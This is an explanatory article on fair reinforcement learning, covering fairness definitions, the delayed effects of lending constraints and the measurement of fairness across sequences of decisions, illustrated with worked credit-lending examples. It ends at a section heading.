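# Fair reinforcement learning: fairness over sequences of decisions and how to evaluate it

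## What is fair reinforcement learning, and where did it come from?

Fair reinforcement learning studies how a system that makes many decisions over time can treat people or groups fairly. Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program tries actions, observes the results, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Most research on algorithmic fairness deals with the simpler case of a single round of decisions about a fixed set of people. Fair reinforcement learning also considers later rounds and how earlier decisions have changed them.

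Suppose a bank lends once a year to applicants from two groups, A and B. Each January the bank approves some applicants and denies the rest, and during the year the borrowers repay or default. The next January, the pool of applicants is slightly different. Some of last year's borrowers have better credit records, some have worse ones, and some of the people the bank denied have stopped applying.

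### Lending as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for a process like this is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the process is in some *state*, which for the bank is this year's pool of applicants and whatever the bank knows about them. The bank takes an *action* (approve these, deny those) and receives a *reward*, and the process moves to a new state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

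*Simulating Eutopia* (Palit, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes lending in this form. The state contains every applicant's features, group and requested loan. The action is a list of approvals and denials. The reward is the lender's profit: the interest if the borrower repays, minus the whole loan if the borrower defaults, and zero if the lender denies the application. At 10 percent interest, a loan of 1,000 therefore earns 100 or loses 1,000, so the bank avoids an expected loss only if the applicant's probability of repaying is at least 1/1.1, or about 91 percent. Group membership is part of the state but not the reward, so a bank that maximises this reward may lend very unevenly across groups without any sign of it in its profit figures.

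A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Run a policy for several years and the result is a *trajectory*, the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a profit of 100 that arrives ten years from now counts as roughly 35 today. The last piece of vocabulary is the *action value*, written Q. It is the return the bank can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* now and follows policy π from then on:

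$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a,\ \text{then } \pi\,\right]$$

Suppose a bank can lend this year only to applicants of a familiar type, for a profit of 100, or can also approve people from group B with short credit histories, for a profit of 60. Under its later policy, it earns 100 a year after the familiar choice and 120 a year after the wider one, because wider lending gives it more customers with a repayment record. With γ = 0.9, the familiar choice has an action value of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 and the wider one has 60 + 0.9 × 120/(1 − 0.9) = 1,140. With γ = 0.5, the values are 200 and 180. The wider choice is worth more when γ is above 2/3, so the discount factor may determine whether it pays to lend to group B.

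### Two definitions of fairness for a single round

The two group-fairness definitions that recur most often in this literature both come from one-shot decisions. Write D = 1 if the bank approves an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and G for the applicant's group. *Demographic parity* requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr(D=1 \mid G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid G=B)$$

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, compares only the people who would repay:

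$$\Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = \Pr(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B)$$

Each side of the second equation is a *true positive rate*: among applicants who would repay a loan, the share who get one. We can compute both rates for ten invented applicants to a bank that approves everyone with a credit score of 600 or more.

| Applicant | Group | Score | Would repay? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 720 | yes | approve |
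| 2 | A | 680 | yes | approve |
| 3 | A | 640 | no | approve |
| 4 | A | 590 | yes | deny |
| 5 | A | 560 | yes | deny |
| 6 | B | 650 | yes | approve |
| 7 | B | 590 | yes | deny |
| 8 | B | 570 | no | deny |
| 9 | B | 540 | no | deny |
| 10 | B | 520 | no | deny |

Demographic parity compares approval rates across groups. The bank approved three of five applicants in group A (60 percent) and one of five in group B (20 percent), a disparity of 40 percentage points. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among the six applicants who would repay. The bank approved two of the four in group A and one of the two in group B, so both true positive rates are 50 percent. The same cutoff therefore satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

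If the bank changes group B's cutoff to pass the first test, it fails the second. With a cutoff of 560 for B, the bank also approves applicants 7 and 8, so both groups have an approval rate of 60 percent. But the true positive rate rises to 100 percent in B while staying at 50 percent in A, and applicant 8 will default on the loan.

Hardt and colleagues had two complaints about demographic parity, and the table illustrates both. First, the bank could match the approval rates by lending to applicants 8, 9 and 10, all of whom will default, while turning away 6 and 7. They note that something like this can happen without malice when a lender has little data on one group. Second, a bank with perfect foresight would approve four people in A and two in B, which would violate demographic parity but satisfy equal opportunity. Equal opportunity also has a weakness, because checking it requires the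 "would repay" column, which a real bank can't fill in for the people it denies. Neither formula includes *why* fewer people in B would repay. Hardt and colleagues proved that situations with quite different causes can produce identical statistics, so no test based only on group, outcome and decision can tell them apart.

### What changes when the decisions repeat

An auditor may need more than the table, because applicants come back changed by the lender's decisions and the lender learns from them. A loan may have paid for professional training and led to a raise, as Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) observe in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, or it may have become a debt the borrower cannot repay. Denials also affect who applies. In the model of Palit and colleagues, a group that the lender keeps rejecting gradually stops applying, so the lender gets no new data about that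 group and cannot discover that it was wrong.

The bank's data also depend on its own past decisions. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, stress that a bank cannot know whether a loan it denied would have been repaid, a problem that statisticians call *selective labels*. Without the six denied applicants in the table, the bank's records show a repayment rate of 67 percent in A, where two of three borrowers repaid, and 100 percent in B, where the only borrower repaid. In the full pool, the rates are 80 percent in A and 40 percent in B. The records reverse the order of the groups, partly because the bank chose whom to observe and partly because one person is too small a sample. Lee and colleagues add that groups with a history of exclusion tend to have the least data, so these errors do not affect all groups equally.

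Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a firm that recruits beyond the kinds of applicant it already understands. This may lower productivity at first but lead to a stronger applicant pool. A fairness rule that ranked options by their immediate reward would forbid both the firm and the bank in the lending example above from ever favouring the wider choice, whatever the later gains. Jabbari and colleagues therefore defined fairness by action values instead.

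A reinforcement learner often has to make decisions about people before it has learned which decisions work well. Job applicants whom a firm rejects while its system is still learning do not get the job once the system improves. Jabbari and colleagues therefore wanted fairness to hold during learning as well as after it. Learning requires *exploration*, which means sometimes taking an action to find out what it does, and this usually involves chance. Lee and colleagues warn that two applicants with the same file may then get different answers, which could in some circumstances breach non-discrimination law. Learning can also be slow. In an earlier experiment they cite, exploring policies overtook a fixed rule only at step 50, which would take 50 years for a bank that revises its policy once a year.

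Lee and colleagues suggest that lenders explore more where uncertainty is greater. A bank that never explores treats every denied loan as a default it avoided, and that assumption most harms the groups the bank knows least about. They say more legal work is needed to determine whether a regulator would accept this approach.

### Bandits and MDPs

Much of the literature uses a simpler model than the MDP. In a *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms") and sees the reward of the one it picked. There is only one state. In a *contextual bandit*, the learner also gets some information before each choice, such as a loan application, but unlike in an MDP, its choice doesn't affect which applications come next.

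A bandit can represent selective labels and the losses from exploration, but not a population that changes in response to decisions. A fairness guarantee for a bandit therefore applies to the bank only if its decisions this year don't affect who applies next year or their circumstances. That may be a reasonable approximation over a week, but not over ten years of lending. Lee and colleagues follow common textbook usage in counting bandits as reinforcement learning, but acknowledge that some researchers reserve the term for problems with long-term dynamics. A paper labelled "fair reinforcement learning" may therefore use a bandit or a model with long-term dynamics.

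Bandits can still be useful. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes work by Li and colleagues on 88,666 job applications to a Fortune 500 firm. Li's team treated the decision to offer a first interview as a contextual bandit and used an algorithm that favours options it is uncertain about. The algorithm more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, and the selected applicants were also more likely to be hired. Conventional supervised learning, which fits a model to past outcomes without exploring, also improved hiring rates but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Because the data were past records, the result does not show how future applicants would respond to such a system.

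### Origins

The study of fairness in bandits began with *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016). In its set-up, each arm is a population, one applicant from each population arrives in every round, and a lender picks one. The lender must never give an applicant a higher chance of being picked than another applicant with a higher expected reward. A profit-seeking lender who knew the expected rewards would follow this rule anyway, but one who is still learning them must treat two populations alike until the data separate them. In the simplest version, with *k* populations and no individual information, an unconstrained learner starts to do well after a number of rounds proportional to *k*, while any fair learner may need a number proportional to *k*³. For ten populations, that is the difference between 10 and 1,000 rounds, up to constants. The rule does not require equal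 lending rates, so a population that is less creditworthy on average may receive fewer loans.

Largely the same researchers then extended the idea to MDPs (Jabbari and colleagues, 2017). The following year, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* that common one-shot criteria can harm the group they aim to protect after even one step of feedback. In February 2020, Google Research released *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), a set of components for building simulations of such effects, which let researchers compare policies in a shared environment.

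Gajane and colleagues surveyed both theory and applications in 2022. Reuel and Ma's survey, *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), catalogued definitions of fairness and identified gaps in the research. For example, they found that researchers have often treated fairness as a goal for the final time step and paid little attention to the steps before it. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (Gohar, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed work on long-term fairness whether or not it used reinforcement learning.

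Reuel and Ma credit Jabbari and colleagues with starting the field, which is right for work that grew out of concerns about discrimination. But Reuel and Ma's bibliography also includes older papers by engineers, who used reinforcement learning to study fairness in air traffic around Brasília in 2010 and to share video-streaming quality among viewers in 2014.

### What "fair" refers to

Engineering problems still make up a large part of fair reinforcement learning. Gajane and colleagues separate *societal* fairness, which concerns unfavourable treatment because of attributes such as race or gender, from *non-societal* fairness, which concerns how a system divides up a resource. The first kind includes lending, hiring and much of the work on recommendation, where a system that maximises clicks can neglect minority users or creators. The second kind includes wireless scheduling, where no user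 should be shut out of the network, and traffic lights, where a controller that minimises total waiting time may leave one road waiting far longer than the others. Reuel and Ma add drones that provide network coverage, human-robot teams in which the best worker gets every task and burns out, and smart-home devices that serve several people who prefer different temperatures.

Most work of the second kind involves no protected groups. The "users" may be roads or data flows, and fairness means that none of them does much worse than the rest. Some of the mathematics also applies to groups of people. For example, a formula that gives extra weight to the worst-off road can give extra weight to the worst-off group of borrowers. The evidence carries over less easily, because a traffic controller that equalises waiting times has not been shown to prevent discrimination, and controlling traffic involves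 neither selective labels nor decisions that change people's creditworthiness.

In 2022, Gajane and colleagues found that practice lagged behind theory in work on societal fairness. Most theoretical papers were motivated by discrimination, but most applications were in other areas. Even the applications they list under societal fairness include the hiring study on past records and a vaccine-allocation problem that Srinivasan calls stylized. Reuel and Ma found that the definitions of fairness in use were highly inconsistent, and some were mutually exclusive. They saw no structured method for choosing among them, so researchers often picked one without much justification.

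## Why can decisions that are fair today make groups less equal later?

A loan can leave the borrower better or worse off, so a rule that gives a group more loans can lower that group's average credit score. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens in a model with one round of lending and its consequences. Other researchers modeled many rounds and reached conflicting conclusions, mostly because they made different assumptions about how getting or being denied a loan affects people.

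### The one-step model

Liu and colleagues start with two groups whose credit scores have different distributions. They call the disadvantaged group A, so from here on A is the group with the lower scores, unlike in the ten-applicant table above. A person with score *x* repays with probability ρ(*x*), which rises with the score and does not depend on the group. The bank's expected gain from lending to that person is

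$$u(x) = u_+\,\rho(x) + u_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

where u₊ is the profit on a repaid loan and u₋, a negative number, is the loss on a default. The borrower's expected change in score has the same form:

$$\Delta(x) = c_+\,\rho(x) + c_-\,(1-\rho(x))$$

Here c₊ is the number of points a borrower gains by repaying and c₋, again negative, is the number lost by defaulting. The scores of people the bank denies stay where they are. In reality a denied application can lower a score slightly, but Liu and colleagues consider this small next to the effect of a default. The change in a group's mean score is then

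$$\Delta\mu = \sum_x \pi(x)\,\tau(x)\,\Delta(x)$$

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x* and τ(*x*) is the probability that the bank lends to someone with that score.

Suppose the bank lends to a group's members from the highest score down. Nearly all of the first borrowers repay, so the group's mean score rises. Defaults become more common further down the list, and eventually each extra loan lowers the mean. A plot of the change in mean score against the share of the group that gets loans therefore looks like a hill. Liu and colleagues call it the *outcome curve*.

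The baseline is the point on this curve that a profit-maximising bank would choose. A policy causes *relative improvement* if the group's mean score rises by more than it would at the baseline, *relative harm* if it rises by less, and *active harm* if the mean falls. Lending either too little or too much can cause relative harm.

### Why profit maximisation cannot lower the mean

The bank breaks even on a borrower whose probability of repaying is |u₋|/(u₊ + |u₋|). The borrower's score stays the same, on average, if that probability is |c₋|/(c₊ + |c₋|). Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even probability is higher, because a default costs the bank far more than a repayment earns.

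Under this assumption, every loan the bank wants to make also raises the borrower's expected score, so maximising profit cannot cause active harm to a group on average. Some individual borrowers will still default and lose points. The gap between the groups can also widen, because the group with more high scorers gets more of the beneficial loans.

The assumption is less likely to hold when the bank can recover most of its money after a default, for instance by seizing a house. If the bank loses only as much on a default as it gains on a repayment, it will lend to people with a 60 percent chance of repaying. If a repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's credit score and a default removes 150, those borrowers lose 15 points on average.

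### A worked example

Suppose a bank gains 1 on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default. The borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. The bank breaks even on average when the chance of repayment is 80 percent, while the borrower's expected score change is zero at 67 percent. Applicants come in three types, and A makes up 15 percent of them.

| Chance of repaying | Share of A | Share of B | Bank's expected gain | Expected score change |
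|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 80% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 10% | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 10% | −2.0 | −60 |

Loans to people with a 0.9 chance of repaying benefit both the bank and the borrowers on average, while loans to people with a 0.4 chance hurt both. People with a 0.7 chance benefit on average from loans that lose the bank money.

A profit-maximising bank lends only to people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, who make up 20 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B. Group A's mean score rises by 0.2 × 52.5 = 10.5 points.

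Under demographic parity the bank must lend to the same share of both groups. Cutting B's rate to 20 percent would forgo a lot of profit, so the bank considers a higher shared rate. Between 50 and 80 percent, each extra percentage point earns 0.425 per 100 applicants from good borrowers in B and loses 0.30 on A's weakest applicants. The bank therefore raises the rate to 80 percent, where B runs out of people with a 0.9 chance of repaying. A's mean score changes by 10.5 + 0.3 × 7.5 − 0.3 × 60 = −5.25 points, which is active harm.

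Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates. In A, 59 percent of people would repay, compared with 83 percent in B. If the bank lends to the top 50 percent of A, it reaches 39 of every 59 people who would repay, a true positive rate of 66 percent. It matches this rate in B by lending to 61 percent. The bank stops there because raising both rates by another point would earn 0.39 per 100 applicants in B but lose 0.44 in A, where it would have to make many bad loans to find each extra person who repays. A's mean score then rises by 10.5 + 2.25 = 12.75 points.

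| Policy | Lending rate, A | Lending rate, B | Score change, A | Score change, B | Profit per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | 20% | 80% | +10.5 | +42 | 35.5 |
| Demographic parity | 80% | 80% | −5.25 | +42 | 24.3 |
| Equal opportunity | 50% | 61% | +12.75 | +32 | 25.2 |

Group A's outcome curve peaks at a lending rate of 50 percent. It falls back to its level under profit maximisation at about 54 percent and reaches zero at about 71 percent, so demographic parity overshoots by far.

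The gap between the groups widens by 31.5 points under profit maximisation, 47.25 under demographic parity and about 19 under equal opportunity. Equal opportunity widens it least partly because the bank turns away people in B whose scores would have risen. A smaller gap therefore does not prove that the disadvantaged group gained.

### How group size changes the ranking

The bank covers its losses in A with its profits from B. If A is small, the bank can satisfy a fairness constraint cheaply by lending too much in A, but if A is large, cutting lending in B costs it less. The table below shows the change in A's mean score for different values of A's share of applicants, with everything else held fixed.

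| A's share of applicants | Profit maximisation | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13.5% | +10.5 | −5.25 | −5.5 |
| 13.5% to 20% | +10.5 | −5.25 | +12.75 |
| 20% to 50% | +10.5 | +12.75 | +12.75 |
| 50% to 52% | +10.5 | +10.5 | +12.75 |
| Above 52% | +10.5 | +10.5 | +10.5 |

When A makes up 10 percent of applicants, equal opportunity is slightly worse for A than demographic parity, and both do active harm. At 30 percent, the two constraints are equally good for A, and both are better for A than profit maximisation. At 60 percent, neither constraint changes A's lending. The bank satisfies demographic parity by cutting B's lending rate from 80 to 20 percent. Both groups then gain 10.5 points, and the gap between them stays constant only because B gets fewer useful loans.

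Liu and colleagues proved that this sensitivity is general. Either constraint can produce improvement, stagnation or decline, and neither is always better. They also found a class of cases that favours equal opportunity. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is shifted down, then, under some mild conditions, equal opportunity helps A whenever demographic parity does, and for some group sizes it helps A when demographic parity harms it.

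Equal opportunity can lead the bank to lend less to A than profit maximisation would. Suppose 30 percent of A has a 0.9 chance of repaying and the other 70 percent has a 0.1 chance, while B splits evenly between chances of 0.9 and 0.7. A profit-maximising bank lends to 30 percent of A and 50 percent of B. But it reaches 79 percent of the people in A who would repay and only 56 percent of those in B, because many of B's repayers have a 0.7 chance, just below the bank's cutoff. If A is 15 percent of applicants, the most profitable way to equalise these rates is to cut A's lending to 21 percent. Demographic parity never reduces lending to a group that starts with the lower lending rate.

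### The experiment on credit scores

Liu and colleagues tested the model on 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk credit scores from 2003, which range from 300 to 850. They compared Black consumers, weighted at 18 percent, with non-Hispanic white consumers, weighted at 82 percent. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. The score changes were the same as in the worked example, +75 for repayment and −150 for default. They let the link between score and repayment differ by group to match the data.

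When a default lost the bank four times what a repayment earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's mean score, while equal opportunity raised it about as much as profit maximisation did. When a default lost ten times what a repayment earned, no policy lowered a group's mean score. A bank facing such losses is very reluctant to make risky loans, so it meets demographic parity at a lower common lending rate. Liu and colleagues suggest that fairness constraints may be more useful in such cases, because an unconstrained bank would turn away many people who would benefit from a loan.

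Liu and colleagues used real scores and repayment rates in this experiment, but they chose the score changes of 75 and 150 points themselves and did not follow any borrower after a loan. The experiment therefore shows that harm is possible with realistic score distributions, but it does not measure how often real lenders cause it.

### When the bank underestimates a group

The analysis so far assumes that the bank knows everyone's chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues also considered a bank that systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores. This bank lends too little to the group when it maximises profit, and lends less than it otherwise would under either constraint. Both effects strengthen the case for a constraint, because profit maximisation serves the group worse and a constraint is less likely to make the bank lend too much.

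Suppose the bank in the worked example wrongly estimates that half of group A's best applicants have only a 0.7 chance of repaying. A profit-maximising bank then lends to only 10 percent of A, and the group's mean score rises by 5.25 points instead of 10.5. The range of lending rates that would raise the mean score by more than this profit-maximising baseline widens from between 20 and 54 percent to between 10 and 62.5 percent.

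### Aiming at the outcome directly

If a bank can predict how loans change scores, it can aim to help people directly instead of using equal rates as a stand-in. Liu and colleagues propose that it maximise the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on how much profit it gives up. The best policy is again a cutoff, which the bank lowers until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit.

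In the worked example, this means lending to 50 percent of A and leaving B's rate at 80 percent. A gains the same 12.75 points as under equal opportunity, but the bank gives up 2.25 per 100 applicants instead of about 10, and nobody in B loses a loan. With a budget of 1 per 100 applicants, the bank could lend to 33 percent of A. However, the approach depends on an accurate prediction of Δ(*x*), which is hard to get, and it ignores B, so the gap between the groups still grows by about 29 points.

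The cost to the bank may also be smaller once later loans are counted. Valdrighi and colleagues used the same kind of score changes but applied each policy a second time, to the population it had produced. Lending to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs nothing on average. If the borrower repays, their score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, the bank can refuse them next time. A slightly lower cutoff therefore raises the bank's later profit whenever repayment improves a borrower's prospects.

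Valdrighi and colleagues ran a simulation on the 2003 credit data, trying different weights for the bank's losses and the worse-off group's rejection rate. When repayment raised a borrower's credit score by 75 points, every fairness weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice, because some higher weight was at least as good for both the bank and the worse-off group and better for one of them. At a weight of 0.19, the cutoff for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580 and the cutoff for white applicants did not change. When they instead penalised the difference between the two groups' rejection rates, the cutoff for white applicants rose too. White applicants were 88 percent of the sample, so the bank lost more on them than it gained elsewhere, and its later losses were lowest with no weight on fairness.

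They also found a case in which a bank's measured performance improves because its borrowers are worse off. They assumed that repaying a loan does not raise a borrower's credit score and that defaulting lowers it by 150 points, and they measured the bank's loss by its prediction errors. As the bank lent to more Black applicants, many defaulted and their scores fell. The bank then correctly rejected them, which raised its accuracy. This false improvement disappeared when they measured loss by the bank's profits and losses on the loans it made.

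### Many rounds: does approval help or discourage?

Liu and colleagues studied only one round of decisions because designers usually re-evaluate a system periodically, and because wider economic changes may matter more than lending decisions over longer periods. But if a bank keeps the same rule for years, the effects may build up or cancel out. In a long simulation by Palit and colleagues, for instance, a lender trained for equal opportunity soon met its target and from then on behaved like a profit maximiser.

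Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, followed each group's *qualification rate*, the share of its members who would repay. The bank in their model sees a score but cannot see directly who is qualified. Each year it chooses the most profitable policy for that year, with or without a fairness constraint. People then react to the decision, and some gain or lose their qualification. If *q* is the qualification rate, then

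$$q_{t+1} = (1-q_t)\,g_0 + q_t\,g_1$$

where g₀ is the probability that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g₁ is the probability that a qualified person stays qualified. Both are averages over the people the bank approves and the people it denies, so they change with the bank's policy. If g₀ and g₁ settle down, the rate does too, at g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀).

In a hypothetical example, 40 percent of unqualified people become qualified after getting a loan, perhaps because it paid for training, and 90 percent of qualified people stay qualified. After a denial, the figures are 20 and 80 percent. If everyone in a group gets a loan, the group's qualification rate settles at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80 percent. If nobody does, it settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 50 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this the "leg-up" effect. The figures could also be reversed, if people who have already been approved make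 less effort. Under this "lack of motivation" effect, the group with all the loans settles at 50 percent and the group with none at 80 percent.

The same fairness constraint can therefore have opposite results. Zhang and colleagues proved this for two groups that respond differently to decisions but have the same score distribution among their qualified members and the same score distribution among their unqualified members. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged if the leg-up effect dominates, and widen it or leave it unchanged if lack of motivation dominates. The disadvantaged group stays behind in both cases.

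They also considered groups that respond identically but whose scores differ, for instance because a test is biased. They assumed that unqualified people in one group tend to score lower than unqualified people in the other. With a leg-up effect and large enough profits on good loans, equal opportunity always narrows the gap, while demographic parity either narrows it or reverses it, leaving the other group behind. If the groups would have become equal without any constraint, imposing either one makes them unequal whenever their score distributions differ.

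Zhang and colleagues ran simulations on the 2003 credit data with a leg-up effect. They considered this effect plausible because studies of group lending had found that training and leadership among borrowers improve repayment. In the simulations, demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. For some response probabilities, equal opportunity led to a wider gap in repayment rates than no constraint did.

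The process doesn't always settle. Zhang and colleagues also simulated decisions about whether to jail people, starting from COMPAS, a dataset of predictions about reoffending. They tried 125 sets of response probabilities for each combination of effects. When lack of motivation was the dominant effect and there was no fairness constraint, the rates kept oscillating in 29 percent of the sets. In those cases, the measured gap could depend heavily on the year in which the evaluation stopped.

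### When denial also does harm

In the model of Williams and Kolter (2019), in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making*, being denied credit damages a group's prospects. They describe a group by its members' chances of repaying, with mean μ. The mean changes each round according to

$$\mu_{t+1} = \beta\,p\,\mu_+ + \nu\,(1-p)$$

where *p* is the share of the group that gets loans and μ₊ is the average chance of repaying among those borrowers. The constant β is slightly below 1 because defaults do more harm than repayments do good, and ν is the low level towards which people without loans drift. In their main example β is 0.99 and ν is 0.2.

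The bank in this example has the same payoffs as the one above, a gain of 1 for every 4 it risks. If it cares only about this year's profit, it uses a cutoff of 0.8 for everyone and the two groups eventually become equal. But if it plans ahead, with a discount factor of 0.6, the groups can end up unequal. A group that starts with a mean of 0.76 or higher ends at 0.976, and a group that starts lower ends at 0.617. This happens because a bank that plans ahead will lend at a loss for a while to improve a group's finances, but only if it expects to earn the money back. It therefore invests in the group that is already close to creditworthy and neglects the other.

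Williams and Kolter then proved that a broad class of fairness constraints prevents the split. The class includes demographic parity, equal opportunity and a single cutoff for everyone. Under any of them, a disadvantaged group never faces a stricter cutoff than an advantaged one, so it catches up. The proof requires the bank's interest rate to stay below a limit, which is 395 percent with these constants.

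Groups can become equal without becoming better off. In Williams and Kolter's simulation on the 2003 credit data, the groups diverged without a fairness constraint, and the Black group stagnated. Equal opportunity and demographic parity each raised both groups, although demographic parity lowered the white group's mean at first. A single cutoff made the groups equal but left both worse off. To apply the model, Williams and Kolter had to assume that the two groups' distributions differed only in their means, which makes full equality easier to reach than with the real distributions.

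Williams and Kolter found that if the bank misjudges one group more than the other, the two groups almost never become equal under any constraint in the class. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that underestimating a group strengthens the case for constraints, because a constraint may improve on what a biased bank would otherwise do and still leave a permanent gap.

### When the number of loans is fixed

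*Dynamic fairness* (Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues, 2019) models an institution that makes the same number of positive decisions every round, like an employer with 50 vacancies. Each person has a score. By assumption, the people with the top 50 scores are the ones who would succeed, and the institution identifies them perfectly. Each group's mean score then loses a fixed fraction of its value and gains an amount proportional to the share of the group that was selected.

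In one example, a protected group has 100 people and the rest of the population has 200. Each round, a group's mean score loses half its value and gains 5 times the fraction of the group that was selected. The protected group starts with a mean of 1.0 and the others with 1.2. The institution selects 13.1 percent of the protected group and 18.4 percent of the others, so after one round the means are 1.16 and 1.52, and the gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.36. The gap keeps growing until the protected group receives no positive decisions and has a mean of 0, compared with 2.5 for the others.

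The institution makes no errors during this process. It selects everyone who would succeed, so the true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups and equal opportunity holds in every round. It also applies the same cutoff to everyone and doesn't use group membership. Of the common fairness definitions that Paaßen and colleagues considered, only demographic parity would require it to change its decisions.

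Under demographic parity, the institution selects 16.7 percent of each group. Both group means get the same boost, and half of the old difference decays each round, so the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.1 in the first round and keeps halving. Both groups end at a mean of 1.67. From then on, the top scorers in each group are also the top scorers overall, so demographic parity no longer reduces accuracy.

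But the others end at 1.67 instead of 2.5. The total score across all 300 people is 500 in both outcomes, because the number of positive decisions is fixed and each adds the same amount. In this model, demographic parity only redistributes that total, whereas in the simulation by Williams and Kolter it eventually raised both groups.

*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) examines a similar difference in an institution that can choose how many people to accept. The institution can achieve demographic parity by rejecting qualified people from the advantaged group or by accepting unqualified people from the disadvantaged one. Which option leaves it better off depends on the payoffs and on group size. A bank that gains 1 from each qualified person it accepts and loses 4 on each unqualified one will accept unqualified people only if the advantaged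 group makes up at least 80 percent of applicants.

If qualified people are at least as likely to stay qualified as unqualified people are to become qualified, rejecting qualified people almost always makes the groups equal in the long run. But the disadvantaged group ends up where it would have been anyway, and if the final gap narrows, it is because the advantaged group falls to that level. Accepting unqualified people does not guarantee equality, but when it leads to equality, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the constraint.

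### Why the models disagree

The most important difference between the models is how a loan affects a marginal applicant, such as someone with a 40 percent chance of repaying. In the example based on Liu and colleagues' model, a loan lowers this person's credit score by 60 points on average and a denial leaves it unchanged, so lending too much is a serious danger. In Williams and Kolter's model, the same person contributes 0.99 × 0.4 ≈ 0.40 to the group's next mean with a loan and 0.20 without one, so the loan helps. The danger is remote in this model because only people with less than about a 20 percent chance of repaying would be better off without a loan, and no sensible bank would lend to them anyway. In Paaßen and colleagues' model, the danger doesn't exist because a positive decision always helps the group.

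| Model | Effect of approval | Effect of denial | Result of fairness constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Good for likely repayers, bad for others | None | Help or harm, depending on group sizes and scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | Encourages or discourages, by assumption | The opposite | Narrow gaps if approval encourages, can widen them if it discourages |
| Williams and Kolter | Good for almost anyone a bank would consider | Pulls the group down | Groups become equal if the bank judges both equally well |
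| Paaßen and colleagues | Always good | Group's score decays | Only demographic parity makes groups equal |

The models also differ in whether the groups can become equal. Williams and Kolter, Paaßen and colleagues, and Mouzannar and colleagues assume that both groups respond to decisions in the same way and differ only in their starting points. Zhang and colleagues let the responses differ, for example because richer families can pay for more preparation after a rejection. If the responses differ enough, no choice of cutoffs can make the groups equal. Zhang and colleagues suggest changing the responses instead by supporting people after an approval or a denial, since raising any probability of gaining or keeping qualification raises the group's long-run qualification rate.

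None of these researchers measured the responses. The simulations on credit data all start from the same 2003 scores and add assumed reactions, so whether they agree depends more on the assumptions than on evidence about borrowers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that response probabilities are extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can reverse a conclusion. A lender could begin by comparing later repayment among applicants just above and just below its cutoff, who are similar except that only those above it got loans. This would estimate the effect of a loan near the cutoff, where a fairness constraint first changes decisions. It would be less useful for estimating the effect on applicants far below the cutoff, to whom demographic parity may also require the lender to lend.

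## How can fairness be measured over a whole sequence of decisions?

Researchers disagree about what to compare between groups over a sequence of decisions. Some compare approval rates each year, some compare total returns, and others compare creditworthiness at the end. These measures can give very different results for the same events.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans in each of two years. In year 1, 80 of the applicants from A and 20 of those from B would repay. In year 2, these numbers are reversed. A shift this large is unrealistic, but it makes the differences easy to see. In year 1, when money is tight, the bank approves half of the applicants in each group who would repay. In year 2, it approves 90 percent of such applicants in each group.

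| Measure | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, year 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| True positive rate, year 2 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Average of the two yearly rates | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Share of all would-be repayers approved | 58% | 82% | 24 points |
| Return (1 per repaid loan, γ = 0.9) | 56.2 | 74.8 | 18.6 |
| Qualification rate in year 2 | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Change in qualification rate | −60 points | +60 points | 120 points |

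An auditor who checked for equal opportunity every year would find no violations. Over the same years, most of group A stopped being creditworthy, and the people in A who would have repaid got far fewer loans than those in group B.

### Adding up yearly gaps

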